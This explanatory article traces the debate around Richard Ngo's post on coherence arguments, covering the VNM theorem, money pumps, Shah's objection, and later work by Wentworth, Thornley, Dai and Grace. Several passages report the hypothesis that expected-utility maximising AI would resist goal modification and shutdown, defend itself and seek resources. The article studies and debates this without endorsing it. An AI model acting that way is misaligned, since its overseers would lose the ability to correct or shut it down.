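# Richard Ngo's "Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept"

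## The claim Ngo was answering: Yudkowsky on coherence and Shah's objection

Richard Ngo is an AI safety researcher, known in part for the long written debates he later held with Yudkowsky about the dangers of advanced AI. On 11 February 2019 he published a blog post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He mainly argued that researchers should stop using formal coherence, the kind of consistency in preferences that certain mathematical theorems describe, to predict how agents behave in the real world. His reasons were that the theorems concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, and that "coherent" has no clear and non-trivial meaning for behaviour observed over time.

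Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that a sufficiently optimised agent will look coherent to human observers. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had replied that any behaviour can count as coherent in this sense, so the conclusion is empty. In the post, Ngo judged Shah "broadly correct" but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it. He later added a note at the top saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful, but that he stood by the overall argument.

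### Utility, lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers only describe the agent's choices, and they describe the same choices if all of them are doubled or a million is added to each. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

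Yudkowsky illustrates the calculation with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple and toss a coin, giving one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The trade has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple. An expected utility maximiser accepts the trade, because its choices fit the rule of taking the option with the highest such average.

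Why go by the average, and not by the best case or the worst? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They placed four conditions, the VNM axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
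- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to a gamble with the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of p(x)u(x) over its outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x.

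The proof starts from an agent that already has preferences over some set of outcomes. It doesn't specify what the agent should want or, more importantly, what counts as an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats consistency of this kind as a minimal account of rationality and sets aside questions about which values are appropriate.

A consistent pattern of choice also doesn't reveal what goes on inside the agent. In the same tutorial, Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who accepts every measure costing less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every measure costing more than $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. An observer could equally well describe Robert as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, and Robert may never have thought of a price.

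### The taxi loop

The VNM theorem does not by itself show that an agent loses anything by breaking the axioms. *Coherence theorems*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, uses the term "coherence theorem" for two kinds of result. The first kind, which includes the VNM theorem, maps consistent choices onto a mathematical structure. The second shows that an agent suffers an avoidable loss unless its behaviour fits some consistent pattern.

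The best-known example of such a loss comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and Yudkowsky adds dollar amounts to it in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. It prefers each destination to the city it just left, but it ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less and may make the trip again. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher one than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher one than San Jose.

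Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. They call the agent's way of acting a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative, here staying in Berkeley, is never worse and sometimes better. As Yudkowsky states, the example assumes that the agent consistently wants money or something money can buy, since otherwise the missing $150 would not be a loss.

The taxi rider's preferences violate transitivity. Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox, a puzzle about how people choose between gambles, to illustrate a violation of independence. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.09 ×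 u($5 million) to be greater than 0.1 × u($1 million). Dividing both sides by 0.1 shows that this contradicts the first inequality.

A trader can charge for this as well. Suppose a switch decides which of the two long-shot gambles a player holds, and two ten-sided dice, one for the tens digit and one for the units, settle the result. The switch starts on the 10% chance of $1 million, and the player pays a penny to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die comes up 9, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays a second penny to move the switch back. If it shows anything else, both gambles pay nothing. Either way, the player would have won the same amount by leaving the switch alone, and saved a penny or two.

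### Yudkowsky's argument about optimised agents

Yudkowsky used examples like these to make a prediction about future machines. Incoherence leads to waste by the agent's own standards, and optimisation strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent should also remove waste wherever a better alternative is easy to find. The pressure could come from programmers who don't want their AI to pay for circular taxi rides, from a reinforcement learning algorithm (which strengthens behaviour that earns reward), from something like natural selection, or from the agent itself once it notices its losses. Nobody has to set out to enforce the axioms, because the process removes particular losses one at a time as they show up as problems.

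Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how the agent appears to humans. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. He illustrates this with an example from probability, where "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Suppose A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. An agent asked only about A may give it a modest probability. When it is then asked about "A and B", the mention of B may prompt it to give the two together a higher probability. Someone comparing the answers would see an inconsistency, although the agent had received no new outside evidence.

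So Yudkowsky claims only that humans will not be able to predict any large violation in advance. The agent can also foresee and eliminate any violation that a human can foresee, and a violation serious enough for humans to care about does enough damage to be worth eliminating. He also found it plausible that advanced agents would strictly obey some theory of rationality for limited reasoners, but nobody had such a theory, and he thought practical conclusions should rest on the claim about prediction.

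Yudkowsky listed several loopholes himself. Some form of optimisation might produce an advanced agent yet overlook one particular kind of incoherence, though the agent would also have to tolerate the flaw, or it would repair itself. Some incoherences may do so little harm that removing them isn't worth even a little computing power; humans might predict those but could not exploit them. The argument also relies on an unstated step from "we cannot predict any violation" to "we should reason about this agent as if it were coherent". He knew of no relevant case where that step fails, but he counted it as a place where the argument could break.

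He adds that the space of possible minds is large enough that some highly optimised designs probably do depart from the pattern systematically. There may be something better than probability theory and expected utility that humans have not had time to find. Developers might also get a powerful system by running known algorithms on a lot of hardware while preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system could be very capable without being highly optimised in the sense the argument requires. Yudkowsky advised that no plan for safe AI should rely on the assumption of coherence without further safeguards.

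### Why the claim mattered for AI risk

People who worried about AI were wary of expected utility maximisers. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, and would also tend to defend themselves and acquire resources. The wider claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued existence help with nearly any project, and an agent that lets someone rewrite its goals will no longer work towards the old ones.

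Combined with Yudkowsky's argument, this makes danger seem to follow from mathematics. A superintelligent system will look to humans like an expected utility maximiser. Maximisers resist correction and compete for resources, and many people feared that a utility function even slightly different from what humans want would lead to catastrophe. If the theorems determine everything else about the system, the utility function is all its designers have left to get right.

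Katja Grace later reconstructed this line of thought in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her premise about danger concerns highly intelligent *goal-directed* agents, which would probably be better at attaining their goals than humans are at attaining theirs. The conclusion therefore follows only with the further assumption that whatever maximises expected utility is also goal-directed.

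### Shah's objection

Shah denied that it is, in his 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, whose title originally used "imply" instead of "entail". He granted that humans should not expect to find exploitable inconsistencies in a superintelligence, but he disputed that people can infer much from this about how the superintelligence will behave.

Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy: the action it would take after every possible history, where a history is the full sequence of states or observations and actions up to that point. The observer can then write down this utility function:

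U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives 1 at every timestep. Over ten steps it gets 10, while an agent that departs from the policy at one step gets 9. So the agent maximises U whatever it does. Shah did not present this construction as new. The construction is useless for prediction, because an observer has to know all of the agent's behaviour before writing U down.

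Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches. If random numbers drive its motors, U can assign 1 to whichever twitch comes next after each history and 0 to everything else, so the robot gets a perfect score. Yet its behaviour is not goal-directed. Shah deliberately left that term to intuition, but it roughly means that behaviour looks aimed at bringing about certain outcomes across many situations. A machine built to maximise twitching might well guard its power supply and hoard spare motors. This robot does neither, and if a motor burns out, U assigns 1 to lying still. Shah adds an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and another that follows a huge table of randomly generated actions. Nobody can run a money pump on any of them, and it is hard to see what exploiting them would mean, since they do not seem to want anything.

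One might object that such agents are stupid, and that the worry was about superintelligence. Shah answers that a twitching robot could in principle have an excellent model of the world, know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, and never use that knowledge to choose an action. If someone refuses to call this intelligence, he says, then their definition of "intelligent" includes having goals, and the question becomes whether people should build intelligent systems at all when other designs might be as useful without the same risks. He wholeheartedly agrees that no one would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from a theorem.

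He also thinks that the classic arguments for danger don't show that a system which maximises expected utility must have goals. Omohundro starts with systems that have goals and argues that they will come to maximise expected utility, which doesn't imply the reverse. The fear of slightly wrong utility functions likewise depends on the kind of function. If a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong, but the result is not a catastrophe. Errors become frightening when they concern some high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and functions built from such concepts are a small and special subset of all possible utility functions.

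Shah concludes that looking like an expected utility maximiser is "a vacuous constraint", and that researchers could therefore try to build advanced systems that are not goal-directed. He still expects that an agent that contains an explicit utility function and computes with it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write into a machine has to be fairly simple. He objects to inferring goals from intelligence alone, but does not deny that people may build goal-directed AI for other reasons. In his next post, he argued that people would probably build goal-directed systems by default, because it is easy to phrase what they want from AI as goals and because the stated aim of reinforcement learning is to produce goal-directed agents. The agents it had produced so far, however, did not look goal-directed to him.

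The construction works because U is defined over histories. In a deterministic world where the observer knows the whole policy, there are no lotteries to compare, so transitivity is the only axiom that imposes a constraint, and ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it passed over satisfies it. Shah allowed that the VNM theorem can have more content if outcomes are world-states, meaning snapshots of the whole world at one instant, rather than entire histories. But he saw no reason to assume that an AI would have a utility function over snapshots, and he thought such functions could not capture everything people care about. Ngo's post examines both ways of defining outcomes.

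## Ngo's argument, step by step

Ngo begins *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* by comparing what the VNM theorem covers with what Yudkowsky predicted. The theorem covers an agent's preferences at a single moment, over lotteries with known probabilities. The outcomes exclude one another, so nobody can watch the agent receive one and then choose again among the rest. Most of the agent's preferences are therefore about hypothetical choices between lotteries. Yudkowsky's prediction was about what humans will see an agent do over time, when it has to estimate the probabilities itself. VNM coherence is not defined in that setting, so anyone who wants to use it there has to supply a definition.

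Repeating the one-off choice doesn't solve this. Someone who has just won $1 million may value the next prize less than they did before winning, and the axioms allow this change.

### Two definitions of coherence over time

To bring in time, Ngo uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each timestep the world is in some state, and the agent picks one of the actions available there. The action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. Ngo treats the real world as an MDP without rewards, whose states are world-states. There are then two natural candidates for what counts as an outcome:

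- *World-states*: the agent prefers some states to others and wants to spend its time in the ones it prefers, regardless of the order in which it visits them or what happened earlier.
- *World-trajectories*: the agent has preferences between lotteries over complete sequences of states and actions. What it wants next may depend on the past in any way at all.

An observer sees only actions, so each definition needs a test for behaviour. For states, the test uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as its own reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

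V(s) = R(s) + max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

R(s) is the reward for state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The agent is coherent if there is some reward function R under which it always took the action with the highest value. When preferences are over trajectories, the agent is coherent if everything it did is consistent with some assumed policy for its future and some preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms.

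The taxi loop separates the two definitions. Here is some algebra to illustrate this, which is not Ngo's own. Let F, J and B stand for being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and suppose each ride costs the agent c > 0 in utility. If each city has a fixed utility, an agent that pays for every ride when it could have stayed put must have

- u(J) − u(F) > c
- u(B) − u(J) > c
- u(F) − u(B) > c

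The left-hand sides add up to zero, so 0 > 3c, which is impossible. There is no contradiction if the agent's preferences are over trajectories, because it may prefer a history in which it pays $150 to ride in a circle, as a tourist might. Yudkowsky presents the loop as a case of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky did not mean preferences over trajectories.

### What preferences over states leave out

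Preferences over states exclude some ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next millennium. No snapshot of the world settles whether the author succeeded, because the records of some earlier year may have been lost or falsified. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a whole great song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

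Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules, or who try to act virtuously, also care about trajectories more than states, and that almost everyone does so to some extent. The same goes for some AI designs. Eric Drexler has proposed building AI as a set of services with bounds on the time and resources each one uses, and such bounds can't be expressed in terms of a single state.

A technical objection is that if the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of the universe today is enough to work out whether somebody read the book in any given year. Ngo replied that expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics. If the objection held, every state would determine its whole history, and preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over trajectories.

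Preferences over trajectories can accommodate all these goals, but they fail for the reason Shah gave, because some utility function always ranks what actually happened first. This problem arises when behaviour is the only evidence. If someone could ask the agent about every possible pair of lotteries over trajectories, its answers might well violate the axioms, but an observer who watches it for a limited number of steps will never see a violation. Ngo considered this a decisive objection to using trajectories for claims about how agents *appear*. The remaining option is preferences over states, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to have them, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that an advanced AI would.

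### Why an observer never sees a violation

Preferences over states have a similar problem. An agent with two equally good options can reasonably take either, so if an agent is indifferent between all states, every sequence of actions is coherent. Ngo doubted that a superintelligence would be indifferent about most of its effects on the world, so one could exclude agents that are indifferent too often. A commenter pointed out that if a reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two trajectories tie for best is zero. The commenter agreed that this makes the exclusion less subjective but doesn't remove the subjectivity or solve the other problems.

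Imperfect information adds a further problem, because a real agent can only do what is best according to its beliefs, and observers can't in general infer those beliefs from its behaviour or its internals. Every agent passes the natural test of coherence, which is whether *some* starting beliefs, updated by the rules of probability, would make each action look best to the agent. The taxi rider, for instance, may have set out convinced that a fortune was waiting at the end of the third ride. One could require the starting beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no consensus on what "reasonable" means.

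Finally, nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Call this state F′. In the algebra above, the condition for the last ride becomes u(F′) − u(B) > c, and the three conditions now add up to u(F′) − u(F) > 3c. This is not a contradiction, because the agent can value being in San Francisco after the trip more than being there before it.

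Leaving memories out of the state would restore the contradiction. But then an agent that left a good place for a bad one in order to learn something, and later came back, would count as incoherent, even though a few bits of information can be very valuable.

People usually ignore such small differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts one a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherence. But strictly speaking, the two offers differ, because accepting the second leads to a state with an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

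So to make Yudkowsky's claim non-trivial, observers have to group outcomes by the features that humans consider important, so that F and F′ count as the same place. They also have to leave out features that extend over time, and assume that the agent has reasonable beliefs and isn't indifferent too often. Someone has to judge which features are important, which beliefs are reasonable and how often is too often. The theorems don't determine these judgements, and once the claim depends on them, it is no longer proven. Ngo therefore preferred Shah's term "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective and doesn't exclude any of the goals that humans have.

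One commenter thought this was beside the point because nobody expects a superintelligence to be predictably stupid in the way the taxi rider is, whether or not anyone can formalise the stupidity. The commenter granted that the right set of outcomes must be larger than the set of states, but thought it must be smaller than the set of trajectories, and that the VNM theorem would probably still be worrying for something in between. Ngo called this suggestive, but replied that nobody had argued that the theorem has important implications where its assumptions are false. He added that violating the axioms might be the best strategy for an agent whose goal is to follow a moral rule.

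### How the post changed

The fuller version of this argument comes from the text Ngo posted on a forum for AI safety researchers. He edited it heavily after noticing problems with his original framing, which he said had, ironically, made the post much less coherent. The blog text uses the same two kinds of outcome but defines coherence directly in terms of observed choices, so it dismisses trajectories at once, without separating what an agent would choose from what observers see it choose. It also omits the objections about indifference and unknown beliefs.

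In the blog text, Ngo objects that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though he later dropped this objection. Blackmail or brain damage, for example, might change an agent's utility function. Ngo doubted that this mattered for very capable systems. An agent with no power loses nothing when its utility function changes, because it couldn't have acted on the old one, but an agent that can shape the world perfectly has, by its current standards, much to lose and nothing to gain from a change.

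A commenter thought the objection was wrong. An agent that foresees its future self pursuing something else could trade with that future self and merge their utility functions, which seems strictly better than working against each other. Ngo replied that he had already set the problem aside as unimportant, but that he hadn't considered this argument and would need to think about it more.

Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions, but Yudkowsky's claim still has a problem, because anyone who predicts coherent behaviour has to say what it is. Ngo's doubts do make the post's title look too strong, since the failure of two definitions doesn't show that every definition fails. Wei Dai had already suggested an intermediate set of outcomes.

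### The complete class theorem

Ngo used the VNM axioms as one representative set of constraints. The alignment researcher John Wentworth considered this a common mistake. In a review of Yudkowsky's tutorial, he complained that people who had only heard of VNM believed they knew what the debate was about, and later said that Ngo's post was one of those he had in mind. VNM takes probabilities as given. Wentworth thought other results were more important because they derive probabilities from the requirement that an agent doesn't waste resources.

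His main example was the complete class theorem, which concerns policies that choose an action for each observation when the world could be in any of several circumstances. Under the theorem, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to every circumstance.

An invented example illustrates this. Suppose one policy has utility 4 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, another has utility 1 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and a cautious policy has utility 2 either way. If the probability of rain is p, the first two have expected utilities of 1 + 3p and 4 − 3p. At least one of these is 2.5 or more for any p, so no belief about the weather makes the cautious policy best. An agent would also do better by tossing a coin to choose between the first two policies, which gives an expected utility of 2.5 whether or not it rains.

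This answers part of Ngo's complaint, since the theorem derives the probabilities. It still has to be given the utilities, since it assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each circumstance, and somebody has to decide what those preferences are about. If the agent also gets a utility of 1 for being cautious, for example, the cautious policy is worth 3 whether or not it rains. It is then the best choice when rain has a probability of one half, and no other policy dominates it.

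Wentworth accepted that any system can count as a maximiser if outcomes are whole histories, and called this a trivial choice of outcomes. He argued that the theorems have content because they assume there are resources such as money or energy, and infer an agent's preferences from what it spends them on. He expected them to imply something substantial even about an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food. But he acknowledged that the existence of suitable resources is an assumption, and that defending it takes further steps that are far from trivial. Shah agreed that the theorems are informative about a particular system when its limited resources are obvious.

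Wentworth and David Lorell later built the restriction on outcomes into a theorem, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their MDP is deterministic, and only the final state has any value. Suppose an agent can reach every state from every other at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. For this policy to be optimal, state A must be worth at least as much as state B, because an agent that starts in A could end in B but stays in A. B must also be worth at least as much as A, since the agent stays in B if it starts there. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

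This is a real example of incoherent behaviour, and it supports Ngo's point about outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell call the restriction to final states "load-bearing", because if earlier steps can also be rewarded, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial choice of rewards. Coherence, they say, concerns utility over "some specific stuff". The proof also depends on what the agent would do from every starting state. Someone who watched the agent once would see it stay in A, as it would if it valued A. Wentworth and Lorell also note that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

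They focus on final states because they think coherence becomes informative when an agent is making long-range plans. A commenter on Ngo's post had similarly suggested in 2019 that the more distant an agent's goal is, the more the agent should look as if it values states. Ngo agreed, but added that this would be equally true if "states" could extend over time.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

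In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems of the kind the argument about AI needs. Such a theorem would show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximising expected utility. The VNM theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

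Shah thought leaving out this condition was a harmless simplification. A year later, Thornley disagreed, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

Completeness is the easier of the two to dispute. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Quite possibly it wouldn't, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They will still choose one if they have to, so an agent that always chooses something may still have incomplete preferences.

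The standard money pump against such agents starts with an agent that holds A. It prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It can adopt the policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference.

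The main reply came from Wentworth and Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni that would benefit them both.

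They can do better by signing a contract in advance. With some probability John gives up his veto, and with some probability David gives up his. They can set the probabilities so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch, which assumes among other things that John and David expect the same trade offers.

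Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which ignores future trades. An agent that expects a later trade for pepperoni can accept anchovy first, without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A far-sighted designer or training process might still complete the agent's preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell had suggested, but that is a different argument from the claim that agents repair themselves.

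Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gave the defence a formal basis. It proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, even under uncertainty, by considering whole plans and choosing one that no other available plan beats. Petersen also responds to the worry that after enough choices such an agent will behave as if its preferences were complete, comparing the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have picked the water.

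Thornley cares about the question because he hopes that training AI systems to have preferential gaps will keep them from resisting shutdown. He doesn't claim that future systems will have incomplete preferences, or that such systems would be safe.

Thornley's objection is separate from Ngo's. Thornley takes A, A− and B as given and asks whether an agent has to rank them, whereas Ngo asks why an observer should treat those as the outcomes. But Thornley's policy also depends on the past. If two agents with the same preferences both hold B and are offered A−, the one that gave up A must refuse, while the other may accept. Whether this difference looks like an inconsistency depends on how much of each agent's history the observer counts as part of the outcome.

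## Replies from training and selection: Dai, Grace and Yudkowsky

The theorems leave open what an agent's preferences are about. Several people accepted this but replied that the process producing the agent might settle it. Programmers, training algorithms and competitors respond to only some differences in behaviour, so the resulting agents may care about a fairly narrow range of things. On this view, the case for expecting goal-directed AI depends partly on how people build AI.

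### Dai's repair

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about decision theory, made an early version of this reply in a 2019 comment on Ngo's post. On Yudkowsky's account, optimisation removes incoherence that is a loss by the process's own criterion, so Dai suggested defining outcomes by what such processes might optimise for. Two world-trajectories count as the same outcome if and only if no optimisation process in the part of the universe we can interact with is likely to distinguish between them.

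Outcomes of this kind are coarser than trajectories but can still extend over time. Someone might well care whether people read a book every year for a millennium, so a history in which they did is a different outcome from one in which they didn't. Nobody is likely to care about the exact pattern of static on a television, so histories that differ only in the static are the same outcome.

This blocks Shah's construction for the twitching robot. Suppose the robot twitches according to a random sequence R. Shah's utility function gives the top score only to R. But no optimisation process is likely to distinguish between R and some other random sequence R′, so both belong to the same outcome and must have the same utility.

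Valuing twitching in general wouldn't explain the robot's behaviour, because a robot that valued twitching would protect its motors, and Shah's robot lets them burn out. But an observer could still suppose that the robot is indifferent between all outcomes, which makes any behaviour coherent, as Ngo had pointed out. So Dai's repair gives the claim some content, but it still needs a rule against too much indifference.

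Ngo answered by quoting a passage from *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, in which Shah agrees that nobody would build a twitching robot but calls this an empirical fact about the people or processes that build agents. Ngo added that coherence arguments don't help much if people are going to argue from empirical facts about which goals to expect. Dai replied that Ngo's post opens with the charge that any behaviour can be rationalised, so it was worth pointing out a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky to which that charge doesn't apply.

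Shah gave a similar answer to a commenter who wanted to restrict utility functions to world-states. He wanted to know why an AI would have preferences over world-states before reasoning about one that did. He thought there were good reasons to expect something like this, for example that humans will want goal-directed agents. But anyone who accepts such a reason already expects goal-directed behaviour and doesn't need the theorem.

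Another commenter, who had co-written an earlier paper containing Shah's construction, thought there was also a physical reason. A policy with a separate random action for every possible history would need a table larger than the universe, so the agents people build can't be at that extreme. Shah pointed out that a robot driven by random numbers needs no table, but agreed with the broader point.

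### What Yudkowsky had claimed

Dai was also unsure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw. Shah took the conclusion to be that any intelligent agent is an expected utility maximiser, so any approach to safety that doesn't work through the utility function must fail. Dai answered that Yudkowsky had explicitly disclaimed this. Yudkowsky distinguishes cognitively powerful agents from highly optimised ones, and he predicts coherence only for the highly optimised ones.

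The argument assumes that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. Yudkowsky gave this assumption a 75% probability in a companion article.

Shah said he didn't understand the estimate. On an ordinary reading he would have put the figure above 95%, since nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by accident. Yudkowsky's exception for systems that run known algorithms on a lot of hardware also puzzled Shah, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, seemed very optimised to him. He was still somewhat confident that he had captured the gist of Yudkowsky's view, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

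Dai thought researchers should be careful about attributing errors to each other, because outsiders rely on reputation to judge claims in a technical field. Shah replied that his posts linked to Yudkowsky's writings only as the best explanation of a view, and that the view was common enough to be worth refuting regardless of who held it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, offered another reading in a review of Shah's post. Kosoy took Yudkowsky to be claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser, which makes expected utility the right mathematical model for such agents. Kosoy agreed with Shah that the theorems don't imply goals, and that the model is nearly empty without further constraints. Kosoy concluded that the VNM theorem's assumptions aren't good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour, and that researchers should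 look for better ones.

This is close to Shah's position. A year after his post, he wrote that the theorems "simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think". He thought the arguments for AI risk were based on intuitions, though he did not consider them wrong, and that people came away from Yudkowsky's talks and tutorials believing there was a proof.

The two disagreed more about whether people could do without goal-directed AI. Kosoy argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term planning, and that the ability to plan this way is goal-directed behaviour almost by definition. Shah cited Google Maps as a system that plans without seeking resources or survival. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model will show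 that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy added that having a human carry out the plans wouldn't help, because a human who follows a plan without understanding it is an extension of the AI.

Shah had also changed his mind about deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train large neural networks. When he wrote his 2018 posts, he did not think it would be enough for human-level AI. He later gave it more of a chance, which made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems. He said it was not clear that the method leads to goals, but later in the same discussion he called that outcome likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt".

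### Grace's argument

Katja Grace made the most detailed case for a link between coherence and goals in her 2021 essay for AI Impacts. She first objected that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while what matters is probability. Even if coherence doesn't completely rule out any behaviour, it could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

Her second objection was that an agent can look coherent without being coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. A bot might buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept a discount of $1 a week for only using the gym in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for no more than the original membership offered. An observer could make this look coherent by saying that the bot likes agreeing to things, or wanted exactly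 this sequence of deals. But if the bot actually wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these wants differently in different comparisons, then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace uses an example of two parked cars to suggest that something inside an agent can correspond to preferences, apart from its behaviour. The couple in one car is happy to sit and talk. The couple in the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

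Grace describes three routes by which incoherence might be corrected:

- *Self-correction*: the agent notices that its preferences conflict and revises them.
- *Design and selection*: the people who build the agent, or a procedure that selects for success, make it more coherent.
- *Competition*: coherent agents do better than incoherent ones.

Grace concentrated on self-correction and expected design and competition to work similarly, though she had not thought them through. In a footnote, she says it isn't clear to her that an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. An agent that evaluates things inconsistently might find equally good reasons to become more or less coherent. Design and competition avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on what the agent wants. If someone won't pay more than $13 for a red ball and their AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday,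 they have a reason to fix the AI even if the AI is content.

Coherence allows any behaviour at all, but reform could still lead towards goals because, Grace guesses, a reformed agent usually ends up close to where it started. A creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of purchases, or for something unrelated such as riding dolphins. After reform, it wants roughly what it wanted before and wastes less in getting it, just as a company wastes less when it stops cycling through three chief executives with different plans. AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and reform should make them better at getting them.

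Grace left open whether advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail the Allais test, though she notes that computers have quickly learned other things that took evolution that long. A commenter added that coherence may take a lot of resources to achieve. A creature that keeps losing money to one money pump could adopt a simple fix for that pump and leave the rest of its preferences incoherent.

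### From weak goals to strong goals

Shah replied that Grace was arguing against a view he didn't hold. He thought the argument worked if an agent cares about things and those things are probably simple, but said this already assumes the agent is goal-directed. He had meant to deny that a superintelligent agent must care about anything. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems, programs that apply large stores of specialist knowledge, which nobody would describe as caring about things. He also questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

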